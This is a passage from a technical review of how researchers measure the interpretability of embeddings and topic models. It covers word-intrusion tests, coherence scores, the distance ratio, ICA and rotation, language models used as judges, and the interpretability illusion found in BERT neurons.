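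The ranker also did no better than simpler scores that never use the intruder. One of these represents each top word by the words that occur within five places of it, then averages the similarity of these representations over all pairs of top words. Its per-topic correlation with human precision was 0.639 for Wikipedia and 0.649 for the *New York Times*. Human coherence ratings correlated with precision about as strongly, at 0.665 and 0.641, so a program that reproduced the ratings exactly would still leave much of the variation in precision unexplained.

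### Tuning an embedding on coherence

A score that is quick to compute also makes it practical to try many versions of a model and keep the best. Subramanian and colleagues trained SPINE under many combinations of settings, including the number of hidden units, the target for average activation and the amount of random noise in the input. They compared the results on 2,000 words held out of training, using a coherence score from Lau and colleagues. The most coherent versions rebuilt the original vectors poorly and did badly on other tasks, so the researchers set a limit on reconstruction error and chose the most coherent version within it.

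The researchers selected for high coherence before they ran the human test in which SPINE scored 68 and 75 percent. SPINE's high coherence is therefore not independent evidence that its dimensions are readable. The judges' answers are still good evidence of this, because people answered the items and the results were not calculated from coherence scores.

The comparison with sparse coding is less secure. Apart from vector length, sparse coding kept the settings that Faruqui and colleagues had recommended, which were chosen for good performance on a word similarity task. SPINE's settings were chosen using a measure related to the intrusion test, so part of its lead may come from this difference rather than from the autoencoder.

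Tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Subramanian and colleagues also tried their autoencoder with the kind of penalty that sparse coding uses, and its dimensions were less coherent than with SPINE's own penalties at the same reconstruction error. However, they measured coherence with the automatic score in that comparison. A fair human test would tune both methods on the same coherence score, with the same limit on reconstruction error, before showing judges the resulting dimensions.

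### Coherence of sentences

Coherence can also be used to assess sentence embeddings, but it requires a measure other than co-occurrence because most sentences occur only once. In *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018) replaced PMI with a measure of sentence similarity. For each dimension, they took the ten sentences with the highest values, removed very common words and averaged the similarity over all 45 pairs.

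They tried three measures of similarity. The simplest, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of words that two sentences share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Sentences reduced to *cat, laying, couch* and *cat, laying, suitcase* share two words out of four and score 0.5. The second measure compares word counts in a similar way. Neither treats related words such as *couch* and *sofa* as similar. The third, based on the Word Mover's Distance, does. It finds the smallest total distance that the words of one sentence must move in a word2vec embedding to match the words of the other. A minus sign turns this distance into a similarity, so scores closer to zero indicate more similar sentences.

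The researchers trained networks to encode and rebuild sentences from photograph captions and film dialogue. Some networks had ordinary dense encodings. For others, the researchers either applied sparse coding after training or forced the network to use only a few non-zero values during training. The table gives scores on the third measure.

| Encoding | Captions | Film dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of sentences | −3.12 | −2.06 |
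| Dense | −3.00 | −1.85 |
| Sparse coding, at most 15 non-zero values | −2.86 | −1.88 |
| Network keeps its 15 largest values | −2.86 | −1.76 |
| Network with a variable number of non-zero values, best setting | −3.25 | −2.01 |

Trifonov and colleagues conclude that sparsity makes the dimensions more interpretable. On captions, the results for the sparsest versions of the first two sparse methods support this, but the third method scored below random pairs of sentences. On film dialogue, only two of the eleven sparse models beat the dense model.

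The researchers checked the score only against their own reading of a few dimensions. A dimension whose top captions all describe a person, animal or object *laying* on something scored −2.32, one about parked vehicles scored −2.83, and one in which they found no theme scored −3.12. The scores are in the right order, but three examples can't show how often the score would agree with other readers.

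### The distance ratio

The other family of scores uses only the embedding. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Sparse Word Embeddings Using l1 Regularized Online Learning*, wanted an intrusion test without people. They reasoned that an intruder is easy to find if it lies far from the top words while the top words lie close to one another. The distance ratio measures this. In the form that Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, give, it is:

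DistRatio = (1/d) Σₐ InterDist(a) / IntraDist(a)

IntraDist(a) = Σ dist(wᵢ, wⱼ) / (k(k − 1)), over all ordered pairs of different top words

InterDist(a) = Σ dist(wᵢ, intruder) / k, over the *k* top words

Here *d* is the number of dimensions and *a* is the dimension tested. Both papers use five top words, choose the intruder by the rule of Murphy and colleagues, and average the results of ten runs with different random intruders. The distance is the straight-line distance between whole vectors.

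If the distances between a dimension's three top words are 2, 3 and 4, their average is 3. If the intruder's distances from those words are 5, 6 and 7, their average is 6, and the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means that the intruder is, on average, no further from the top words than they are from one another.

Sun and colleagues made a sparse version of word2vec by penalising non-zero values during training. It scored 1.39, compared with 1.07 to 1.12 for three dense embeddings and 1.24 for sparse coding, all with 300 dimensions. NNSE scored highest, at 1.55, but it ran out of memory on the full vocabulary of 388,723 words that the other methods used, so they trained it on only the 40,000 most frequent. NNSE's test may have been easier because there were fewer rare words that could rank at the top of a dimension.

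The average ratio can be high even when most dimensions are meaningless. Suppose the top words of one dimension are near-duplicates, such as spelling variants of a single name, with an average distance of 0.5. If the intruder is 6 away, the ratio is 12. An embedding with this dimension and nine meaningless ones with a ratio of 1 averages 2.1, which is higher than any score these papers report. It would also score higher than an embedding whose ten dimensions all have a ratio of 2. This happens because the ratio grows without limit as the distance between top words approaches zero.

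Adding up the distances before dividing would prevent this. If the distance to the intruder and the distance between top words are both 6 in each of the nine meaningless dimensions, the totals for all ten dimensions are 60 and 54.5, and the overall ratio is 1.10. Using the median ratio would also limit the effect of a single extreme value. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Yamagiwa and colleagues report medians, so readers can't tell from their averages how many dimensions improved.

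### Rotated vectors and independent components

Park and colleagues used the distance ratio to test whether rotating the axes of an embedding makes it easier to interpret. Suppose a word has a value of 1 on each of two dimensions. Rotating the two axes by 45 degrees changes its values to about 1.41 and 0, so one dimension describes it instead of two. The word's position and its distances to other words stay the same. Psychologists use such rotations to find the few traits behind the answers to a questionnaire. These rotation methods search for a rotation that leaves each word with few large values, each dimension with few large values, or some compromise between the two.

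The researchers trained two dense embeddings on Wikipedia, one with word2vec's skip-gram method and one with GloVe. Their version of the ratio uses cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors but not on their lengths.

| Vectors | Skip-gram | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.258 | 1.095 |
| Sparse coding, 3,000 dimensions | 1.089 | 1.050 |
| Non-negative sparse coding, 3,000 dimensions | 1.081 | 1.074 |
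| Best rotation with axes at right angles | 1.596 | 1.289 |
| Best rotation with axes at other angles | 1.398 | 1.225 |

The top five words in a random dimension of the original skip-gram vectors were *householder, asked, indicted, there, ethnic*, and those in a dimension of the rotated vectors were *twitter, facebook, youtube, myspace, internet*. Rotation that kept the axes at right angles did not change the results on word similarity and analogy tasks, because those tasks depend only on the angles between word vectors.

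It is unclear how much extreme dimensions affect these scores. Park and colleagues describe the score as an average of the dimensions' ratios, but their formula divides one total by another and then divides again by the number of dimensions. With 300 dimensions, that would give scores below 0.01, so the printed formula can't be the one they used.

Yamagiwa and colleagues compared four ways of orienting one 300-dimensional skip-gram embedding. They first whitened it, rescaling the data so that all dimensions had the same variance and none were correlated. Infinitely many sets of axes satisfy this condition. Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses the directions along which the original vectors varied most. Independent component analysis (ICA) rotates these axes further, until the values on each are as far from a normal distribution as possible. This favours axes on which most words have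 values near zero and a few have very large ones. *Ferrari*, for example, has large values on an axis for cars and an axis for Italian things.

ICA scored 1.57 and PCA 1.13. Varimax, one of the rotations Park and colleagues had tried, scored 1.26, and a version that stayed close to the original axes scored 1.04.

### Measuring a list in the space that produced it

*Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* argues that scores of this kind may not reflect how people interpret words, because a program calculates them directly from the embedding. The distance ratio measures whether the top words are close together in the same embedding that ranked them at the top. If the embedding places unrelated words close together, the ratio can count them as related.

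The paper also describes the ratio as effectively proportional to an earlier measure. Any rotation that keeps the axes at right angles leaves the total of that earlier measure unchanged, so by that measure it can only move interpretability from one dimension to another. The two measures can't be exactly proportional, since such rotations raised the average ratio for skip-gram from 1.258 to 1.596. The charge of circularity needs to be checked separately.

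Some of the ratio is indeed automatic, because the top words have similar values on the tested dimension and the intruder has a much lower one, so it is further away on that dimension whatever the words mean. A rough calculation, which none of these papers include, gives the size of the effect. Suppose a 300-dimensional embedding of 50,000 words is filled with random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The five top words on a dimension have values near 3.9, and an intruder from the bottom half averages −0.8. The other 299 dimensions contribute about 598 to the squared distance between any two words. The tested dimension adds almost nothing between two top words, but about 23 between a top word and the intruder. The ratio is then √(621/598), or 1.02.

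The score of 1.04 that Yamagiwa and colleagues found for the nearly original axes is thus hardly better than random numbers would give, while ICA's 1.57 is far better. The score expected from random numbers is higher for shorter embeddings, at about 1.11 for 50 dimensions, and cosine distance raises it to about 1.06 for 300 dimensions. Scores therefore can't be compared directly across embeddings of different lengths or different versions of the ratio.

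The calculation also addresses part of the objection. Only one of the 300 dimensions determines which words rank highest, and the other 299 supply nearly all of the distance. A high ratio therefore means that words with one large value in common are also similar in many other respects. Whole vectors capture word meaning fairly well even when single dimensions do not. For example, Murphy and colleagues found fruit words near *pear*. The comparison between ICA and PCA is especially clean because rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the word lists from both methods are scored with the same distances.

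Sparse coding changes the distances between words as well as the lists of top words. Suppose five top words have vectors of length 1 with a value of 0.3 on the tested dimension, and no two of them share any other non-zero dimension. The cosine distance between any two is 1 − 0.3², or 0.91. An intruder that shares no non-zero dimension with them is at a distance of 1, so the ratio is 1.10. The ratio would be the same whether the five words were all musical instruments or were unrelated.

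This may explain why sparse coding scored below the original vectors in the test by Park and colleagues. With human judges, it scored above them in the studies by Faruqui and colleagues and by Subramanian and colleagues, and in *Word Equations*. The studies used different vectors, and Park and colleagues' vocabulary of more than 300,000 words could have made their sparse dimensions truly harder to read. But they tested neither kind of vector with human judges, so the ratio alone is not good evidence that rotation produces more readable dimensions than sparse coding.

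A ratio near 1 can also understate how interpretable a dimension is when its words share only one property. For example, *sun, lemon* and *honey* are all yellow but occur in very different contexts, so their full vectors may lie far apart. A dimension that grouped them could be clear to a reader and still score badly.

### Using an independent reference

A researcher can take the top words and intruders from one embedding but compute the distances between them in a second, separately trained embedding. This would put dense, sparse and rotated embeddings of any length on the same scale. Random lists would score about 1, because having similar values on the tested dimension would no longer bring words closer together. Trifonov and colleagues already do something similar when they use Word Mover's Distance to compare sentences, since the word embedding it uses is separate from the sentence encodings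 under test.

Measuring distances in a second embedding would not remove every shared error, because two embeddings trained on similar text by similar methods will misplace some of the same words, such as those with several senses. Near-duplicates would still dominate an average of ratios, and words missing from the second embedding would have no score.

Counts from a reference corpus depend less directly on the embedding, but they favour themes whose words often occur together. One dimension that Sun and colleagues found begins with *hugely, enormously, immensely, wildly, tremendously*. These words are obviously related in meaning, but writers usually pick only one of them at a time, so their PMI may be low. An embedding places them together because they occur in similar contexts. One of the scores tested by Lau and colleagues also compares words' contexts instead of counting how often the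 words occur together, so it should rate such a list more fairly.

It is less clear how independent a corpus needs to be. The Wikipedia reference corpus of Lau and colleagues probably contains most of the 10,000 articles behind the Wikipedia topics. Switching to newspaper articles lowered the ranker's correlation with human precision from 0.947 to 0.801 for whole models, but raised it from 0.554 to 0.622 for single topics.

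## Language models as judges of intruder words

Researchers can ask a large language model to pick the word that does not fit from a set of five, just as they would ask a human judge. Methods based on category lists, word counts or vector distances replace this task with a calculation. Using a language model requires no reference corpus or category list, and researchers can mark its answers the same way they mark people's. Musil and Mareček tried this method in a later revision of their paper and proposed it as a fast, cheap alternative to human judges.

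### People and GPT on independent components

Independent component analysis (ICA), which had the highest distance ratio in the comparison by Yamagiwa and colleagues, looks for directions in which the words' values are far from a normal distribution, because mixing independent signals tends to produce normal distributions.

Musil and Mareček trained a 512-dimensional word2vec embedding, mostly on news and parliamentary text, and converted it into 512 components. They tested both ends of each component, which gave 1,024 items. People saw the four most extreme words at one end plus an intruder. For the language models, the researchers drew four words at random from the 20 most extreme, and repeated this to make five test sets. The prompt was "Which word does not fit the following group of words?" The table shows the number of intruders found.

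| Judge | Original dimensions | PCA | Independent components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, average | 317 (31%) | not reported | 426 (42%) |
| GPT-3.5, average of five test sets | 291.5 ± 12.1 (28%) | 273.7 ± 11.7 (27%) | 467.1 ± 6.4 (46%) |
| GPT-4 | 273 (27%) | not reported | 524 (51%) |

The figures after the ± sign are standard deviations over the five test sets. GPT-3.5's lead of 176 items on the independent components is far larger than this spread, so it does not depend on which words the program drew. The 18-item gap between the original dimensions and PCA is much less certain. The standard deviations reflect only the choice of words and intruders, and a newly trained embedding could change the scores by more. GPT-4's results are the least certain, because Musil and Mareček tried it on what they call a limited number of examples and give no spread.

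People agreed with the models about which representation was better. On the independent components, all three annotators found the intruder in 190 items and all chose the same wrong word in 82. On the original dimensions, all three found the intruder in 90 items and all chose the same wrong word in 120.

None of these scores could come close to 100 percent, because most components have a theme at only one end. Musil and Mareček also looked for this pattern without a judge. They assigned each word to the component on which its value was furthest from zero. On about 361 components, more than 70 percent of the assigned words lay on the same side, while on about 161 they lay on both sides. (These counts are averages over several runs and add up to slightly more than 512.) GPT-3.5 found the intruder more often at ends with more assigned words (correlation 0.65).

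The human scores give a rough estimate of how many components are readable. If people always find the intruder at a readable end and guess elsewhere, 426 successes imply about 276 readable ends. If each of these ends belongs to a different component, 54 percent of the components would be readable, compared with 27 percent of the original dimensions.

### The effect of word order

Musil and Mareček first gave GPT-3.5 the five words in random order. It chose words in certain positions more often than others, so its success depended partly on where the intruder was. To correct for this, they asked each question five times and rotated the list so that the intruder appeared once in every position. An item counted as a success if at least three of the five answers were right. A model that always picked the first word would get only one of the five right and fail every item.

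This remedy needs five times as many questions. With five test sets, that is 25,600 questions for each embedding, compared with 3,072 human answers.

The three-out-of-five rule also changes the chance level. A model that guesses afresh each time gets at least three right on only 5.8 percent of items, or about 59 of the 1,024. A model that arbitrarily picks the same word in every order still has a 20 percent chance level. Musil and Mareček report a single random baseline of 204.8, but the right one for GPT could be anywhere from 0 to 205. GPT-3.5's lower score on the original dimensions therefore doesn't show that it was a worse judge than the annotators.

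Rotation doesn't remove every effect of order. Five words have 120 possible orders, but rotation covers only five of them, and those five keep mostly the same words next to each other. Rotation also can't correct a model's preference for certain words. If a model tends to reject rare names, for example, it may do so wherever they appear. The wording of the question may also matter, and Musil and Mareček list prompts among the conditions that need more study.

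Position effects are common when language models answer multiple-choice questions, and one suspected cause is the letters that label the options. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) summarises research in which rotating the options often improved accuracy, while two methods without labels did not reliably do so. An intrusion prompt has no letters, but the position of the words may still affect the answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports position bias in every reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) tested, including when the options were in a plain comma-separated list. In *SCOPE* (2025), GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the Llama models tended to favour the first of five options.

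Position bias matters less for an embedding's average score than for a single dimension's score. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that moved the right answer through all four positions. Average accuracy was very close to that of an ordinary run, in which the right answers were already spread about evenly. Random word order should likewise limit the effect of the bias on the average score in an intrusion test, but if a dimension gets only one question, the bias can't average out for that dimension.

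Position bias probably has the most effect on lists where the judge is unsure which word is the intruder. *Bits or permutations?* cites a conjecture that order matters when a model is unsure between its top two or three choices. It also cites a study in which the bias was detectable only when a model's accuracy was between about 60 and 95 percent. A strong judge could therefore have a position bias that doesn't show up on easy lists.

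### Agreement with people on topic word lists

Musil and Mareček compared total scores, which doesn't show whether people and models succeed on the same items. Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues examined this question for topic models in *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2023). They used 300 topics that people had already judged for *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021), with 26 intrusion answers and 15 coherence ratings per topic, and gave ChatGPT the same two tasks. Each intrusion item had five of a topic's top ten words and an intruder from outside its top fifty.

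People found 71.2 percent of the intruders and ChatGPT found 72.2 percent. Two judges with these scores could still disagree on more than half of the topics, if each failed where the other succeeded. ChatGPT's results did correlate with the human results, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, compared with 0.40 for normalised PMI and 0.64 among people. Part of ChatGPT's shortfall may be statistical, because a model that answers an item once can score only 0 or 1 on it, which limits how closely its scores can follow an average over 26 people.

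ChatGPT did much better at rating coherence. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with people's, compared with 0.44 for normalised PMI and 0.65 among people. ChatGPT's lead over normalised PMI is more impressive because Stammbach and colleagues used the best of many settings for normalised PMI.

The smaller models of 2023 were worse judges. FLAN-T5 XL, an open model, reached 0.28 on intrusion and 0.25 on ratings, and two other open models gave largely negative results.

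Researchers now routinely use language models as judges. *S2WTM* (2025) uses GPT-4 for both tasks, and *Label Semantic Expansion via Label Guided Neural Topic Modeling* (2026) includes a model's intrusion score among its metrics. *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) also does this, citing the 2023 finding that a model's accuracy on intrusion approaches that of people. That finding supports comparing averages, but the correlation of 0.36 gives little reason to trust a model's judgment of a particular topic.

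Newer models can find obvious intruders. In *Toward Purpose-oriented Topic Model Evaluation enabled by Large Language Models*, Tan and D’Souza (2025) added an unrelated word by hand to lists of topic words, such as *Shakespeare* in a topic on renewable energy, and tested whether eight open models could find it. They tested each model on 100 topics from each of three collections. The models' average accuracy ranged from 81 to 92 percent.

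The differences between the collections suggest that this test was easy. The models rated topics from tweets as the least coherent, yet found 95 percent of the added words in them, compared with 83 percent in topics from newsgroup posts and 85 percent in those from agricultural research. If success depended mainly on coherence, the score for tweets should have been the lowest. The added words may have been so out of place that they stood out even in a poor list, as some intruders did in the 2009 data. The choice of intruder can also have a large effect in tests that use sentences. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), GPT-4.1's accuracy ranged from 72.4 to 94.6 percent, depending on how the examples and the intruder were selected.

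Evidence on how closely newer language models agree with people comes from related tasks, and it is mixed. In *When Lexical Change Misleads*, Karakkaparambil James (2026) studied topics whose vocabulary changes over the years. GPT-5.5 and three annotators rated how similar each topic's final theme was to its first one. GPT-5.5's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.479 with the annotators' ratings over 120 topics. The correlations on three collections were 0.502, 0.609 and 0.721 for one topic model, and 0.445, −0.086 and −0.190 for the other. Each of these six figures is imprecise because it comes from only 20 topics, but the contrast between the two topic models is large. Checking GPT-5.5 only on the first topic model would therefore have led a researcher to trust it too much on the second.

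*ProxAnn* (Hoyle and Boyd-Graber, 2025) had more success with a task based on documents. The judge reads several texts from one topic, identifies what they have in common, and decides whether other texts belong with them. The best language models were statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator. Whole documents give a judge much more context than five separate words, so this result may not hold for word intrusion.

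### Whose interpretability a model measures

A language model can find an intruder by using links that an ordinary reader would not notice. One of Musil and Mareček's components groups the surnames of well-known people called David, including *Archuleta, Nalbandian, Plouffe* and *Souter*. Few readers could identify the singer, tennis player, political adviser and judge from their surnames, and fewer still would think of their first names. Chang and colleagues left out proper nouns for this reason, but a model trained on a lot of news text may well have learned the connection.

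GPT-4's score on the independent components fits this worry. Its 524 successes imply between 399 and 524 readable ends, depending on how many were lucky guesses, compared with 276 for people. But GPT-4 and the annotators judged different lists, and the annotators may have missed some themes because they were rushing.

The results on the original dimensions are evidence against the worry that broad knowledge lets a model find a theme in almost any list. If it did, GPT-4 should have found more intruders than GPT-3.5 on these dimensions too, but it found slightly fewer. GPT-4 did better only where people also found more themes.

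A language model may also share an embedding's mistakes. Both learn from which words occur together, often in the same newspapers and encyclopaedia articles, so both can learn a grouping that is only a quirk of those texts. The three annotators could not have learned such quirks so directly. This problem is a milder form of the circularity in the distance ratio.

A language model may also have memorised the word lists it is tested on. The topics Stammbach and colleagues used were public before they tested ChatGPT. They consider leakage unlikely because the published file stores the topic words separately from the human answers. That makes the answers harder to memorise, but a model that had memorised a topic's top words could find the intruder without the answers, since the intruder would be the only word not on the list. ChatGPT's accuracy of 72 percent is better evidence against widespread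 memorisation, because a model that recognised most of the lists should have scored higher. A researcher can avoid the problem by testing a new embedding with unpublished word lists.

Human judges don't provide a single standard either. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* used philosophy undergraduates with training in the subject to judge topics from philosophy of science journals. They may understand a list of technical terms that would mean nothing to a crowd worker, and a language model could judge more like the students than a crowd worker would. Before replacing a particular group of readers with a model, a researcher should give some of them the same items and compare the answers item by item. When only the model finds the intruder, the researcher can ask it to name the theme and check whether the readers recognise that theme.

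## Tests of whether the scores track interpretability

Lau and colleagues found in 2014 that topic coherence follows human judgments fairly well, but they tested it on LDA and two models of the same period. Neural topic models, which fit topics with neural networks and often use word embeddings, have since become common. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* reviewed forty papers on neural topic models, all of which claimed more coherent topics than earlier models without testing the claim systematically with people.

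There is reason to doubt these claims, because word embeddings hold much of the same information as a table of PMI values. A model that uses them could therefore produce topics that have a high normalised PMI but are no easier to read.

### Coherence scores on neural topic models

The researchers compared LDA with two neural models, D-VAE and ETM, on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles. They tried many settings for each model and kept the version with the highest normalised PMI, as developers often do. They then showed people all fifty topics from each version they kept.

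They used a simulation to decide how many judges they needed. Suppose two models have fifty topics each, and one has four more coherent topics than the other. If judges find 85 percent of the intruders in coherent topics and guess on the rest, the models' average precision differs by about 5.5 points. Detecting this difference nine times out of ten takes about 25 judges per topic, so the eight judges in the 2009 experiment were too few to reliably detect a difference this small. The surveys cost $2,084.91, including a pilot.

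D-VAE had clearly the highest normalised PMI, with an average of 0.256 for its topics on Wikipedia, and LDA came second with 0.156. Human judgements differed much less between models. Every model had an average precision between 0.7 and 0.8 on the intrusion task and an average rating between 2.5 and 2.8 on a three-point scale. D-VAE did better than LDA on the intrusion task but worse on the ratings.

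The researchers estimated how often a coherence score would mislead a developer by drawing two random sets of fifty topics from the 150 for a collection and treating them as rival models, repeating this 1,000 times. When one set had a significant lead in normalised PMI, people's answers showed no meaningful lead in 31 to 48 percent of cases, depending on the task and the reference corpus. A meaningful lead was worth about 2.5 topics out of fifty. The lowest error rate, 19 percent, came from comparing human ratings with C_V, a coherence score that compares the top words' patterns of co-occurrence.

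These error rates apply to models of similar quality. Two models drawn at random from the same pool seldom differ much, so a large share of the leads in coherence score will be false. Coherence scores should be wrong less often when one model is much better than the other.

The table shows some of the widest differences between normalised PMI scores and human results, all from *New York Times* topics. Guessing would find 17 percent of the intruders.

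| First words of the topic | Normalised PMI | Average rating | Intruder found |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| condolences, mourns, mourn, board of directors | 0.38 | 2.60 | 23% |
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
| city, mayor, state, new york | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

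One topic consists of abbreviations from company earnings reports, which often occur together in the newspaper but are unfamiliar to many readers. Judges also reported whether they knew the words, and they did more than 90 percent of the time for LDA and ETM but only 70 percent of the time for D-VAE. D-VAE's human scores rose when the researchers left out answers from people who didn't know the words. Coherence scores still exaggerated the differences between models, with an error rate of 16 percent at best.

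The second and third topics come from death notices and property listings, which are real kinds of newspaper text, yet few judges found the intruder. The death notice topic was rated well, so people evidently saw a connection when they read the whole list. In the intrusion task, *board of directors* may have misled the judges, as *taxis* did in 2009.

### A specialised corpus

*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* makes a similar comparison using 16,917 articles from eight philosophy of science journals. The researchers applied six topic-modelling methods, each with about 10, 25 and 50 topics. Five philosophy students judged each of 330 intrusion items, which had four top words and one intruder.

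Top2Vec, which groups documents by their vectors and describes each group by the words nearest its centre, had the highest C_V at every size, from 0.72 to 0.80. It also had the lowest precision, at 69 percent. BERTopic groups documents in a similar way but picks words that are unusually frequent in each group. Its C_V was only 0.52 to 0.62, but its precision was the highest, at 90 percent. Each precision figure comes from about 55 topics, so the difference between the two has a margin of error of at most about 16 points. The 21-point gap between Top2Vec and BERTopic is therefore probably real, but the other four methods are too close together to rank.

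Some methods may have had intruders that were easier to spot. The researchers used a separate embedding to measure how similar each intruder was to the top words, and judges did slightly worse when the similarity was higher (correlation −0.145). Chang and colleagues had suspected this effect in their correlated topic model. In this study, similarity explained only about 2 percent of the variation between items. Correcting for it lowered BERTopic's precision by 1.35 points and did not change the ranking of the methods.

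### One direction, several meanings

A weakness of the intrusion task is that judges see only a dimension's most extreme words. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows how misleading extreme examples can be. BERT is a language model that can represent a sentence as 768 numbers, one for each neuron in its final layer. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and read the sentences with the highest values on particular neurons.

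The top sentences for neuron 221 had a clear theme in each of three datasets, but the themes had nothing obvious in common. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were about the meanings of songs. Among Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, they began with dates and described events such as a wartime air battle. Among sentences from novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase.

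Two annotators then looked for patterns in lists of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen the sentences. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the lists from single neurons, compared with 14 percent of the lists of random sentences. They also found one in 82 percent of the lists from random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 neurons. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

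Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each collection mostly occupies its own region. The most extreme sentences in any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours with something in common, even if the direction itself has no consistent meaning. Some directions do have a consistent meaning. For 1.9 percent of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation increased in all four collections, compared with 23 to 30 percent within a single collection.

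An intrusion test would not reveal the problem with neuron 221, because judges never compare themes across collections. A judge who saw four questions about songs and one about plumbing would pick the plumbing question as the intruder, and a judge who saw four dated events and an undated description would pick the description. Precision could therefore be close to 100 percent in every collection.

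The same gap exists within a single vocabulary, because a column can have a few related words at the top and hundreds of unrelated ones below. In the 1,000-dimensional sparse model of Murphy and colleagues, the top five words make up about 0.3 percent of the words with a non-zero value in an average column.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets. Testing on four datasets takes four times as many judgments as testing on one, and someone also has to name the themes and compare them. Within a single vocabulary, *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* sampled words below the top-ranked ones, which checks whether a dimension's theme extends beyond its top words. But a dimension with a clear, narrow theme also fails this test, so some tests on language models sample at several levels of activation.

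### A thousand copies of one dimension

Each item tests one dimension, so the overall score does not depend on whether the dimensions differ. For example, an embedding could have 1,000 identical columns that all rank *violin, piano, flute* and *cello* highest. If the intruder can be any word from the bottom half of the ranking, as in *Word Equations*, judges will find nearly all the intruders. But the embedding only shows how closely each word relates to music, so *river* and *verdict* could have the same vector.

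The intruder rule of Murphy and colleagues happens to exclude this extreme case, because no word can rank low in one column and high in another when all the columns are identical. But if a column about rivers replaces one of the copies, its top words can serve as intruders for the other 999, and precision is again close to 100 percent.

A program can detect exact copies by measuring topic diversity:

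TD = |U| / (K · N)

K is the number of topics, N is the number of top words taken from each, and |U| is the number of different words among them. With ten top words per column, the 1,000 copies have a diversity of 10/10,000, or 0.001. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* discarded models with highly redundant topics before showing any to people. This check takes almost no computation, but it misses near copies. If a second column starts with *oboe, harp, viola, trumpet*, it shares no top words with the first, and the pair has the maximum diversity of 1.

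*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* introduces a human task for such cases, called topic word mixing. Judges see eight words, four of them in bold, and decide whether they come from one topic or two. In half of the items, all eight are the top words of one topic. In the other half, four words come from each of two topics, and the bold marks one topic's words. The researchers pair each topic with the one most similar to it according to a separate embedding, so that judges face the hardest distinctions. Judges would mistake a mixture of the two instrument columns for a single topic.

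Top2Vec did best on the word-mixing task, with an average F1 score (which combines missed and false detections) of 0.80, but worst on intrusion. It also had the highest diversity, at 0.98 to 1.00. The two human tasks therefore measure different but overlapping qualities. The paper points out that judges may mistake one incoherent topic for two, so incoherence can also lead to a poor result on word mixing.

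Word mixing took 2,335 further answers, compared with 1,650 for intrusion. Judges also agreed less on word mixing, with a kappa of 0.270 compared with 0.688 for intrusion, perhaps because the researchers had chosen such similar topics. Testing every pair is impractical for large embeddings, since 1,000 dimensions form 499,500 pairs. Testing only the most similar pairs reduces the number to 1,000 at most, but this can miss near-duplicate dimensions if the separate embedding doesn't place them close together.

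### An intruder from another word class

Judges can sometimes spot an intruder by its part of speech, even when the other words have no common theme. In the sample item of Murphy and colleagues, the intruder is the adverb *quickly* among parts of a house, but it would stand out just as clearly among *lawyer, gravel, opera, sponge* and *biscuit*. A few such items can noticeably raise a score. Suppose 40 percent of an embedding's dimensions have a theme that judges always recognise, and judges guess among six words on the rest. Precision is then 50 percent. If judges can always identify the intruder by its part of speech on a quarter of the themeless dimensions, precision rises to 62.5 percent, although the dimensions are no easier to interpret.

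The easiest remedy is to tell judges to ignore a word's grammatical function. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* gave this instruction, as Chang and colleagues had done. It helps when a list has a theme, but when the list has none, a difference in word class may still be the only reason to choose one word over another.

Choosing an intruder with the same part of speech as the other words removes the clue. This requires a program that labels parts of speech, and many words, such as *watch*, can be more than one. It also changes what counts as a theme, because a dimension whose top words have only being adverbs in common would fail the test when the intruder is an adverb too.

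Judges can also identify intruders by other cues, such as word frequency. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* matched each intruder's frequency to the average frequency of the top words, so judges could not pick it out as unusually rare or common. The paper also recommends controlling the intruder's similarity to the top words in advance. Each added condition leaves fewer candidates, and controlling similarity requires another embedding. If the intruder is too similar to the top words, judges will fail even on interpretable dimensions.

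A researcher can measure how much judges rely on clues unrelated to the dimension by replacing the top words with random ones and choosing the intruder by the usual rule. If judges still find the intruder more often than one time in six, the excess comes from those clues. This test requires an extra set of items, perhaps 100 or more for a useful estimate.

### Dimensions with one active word

Misleading top words, duplicate dimensions and easy intruders can all make an embedding look more interpretable than it is, but the test can also make an interpretable embedding look bad. Subramanian and colleagues call one-hot vectors, which give each word its own dimension, highly interpretable. Judges would have to guess the intruders, because three of the four top words in each dimension would be arbitrary. They would find about 20 percent of them, close to the 23 percent for GloVe.

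The problem also affects dimensions with two or three active words. If only *violin* and *cello* are active, a judge who recognises the pair still has to choose among two arbitrary words and the intruder, and will be right a third of the time. With three active words, the judge will be right half the time. A clear theme can lead to a perfect score only when all four words are active. A very sparse embedding can therefore score poorly because its dimensions are too narrow for the test.

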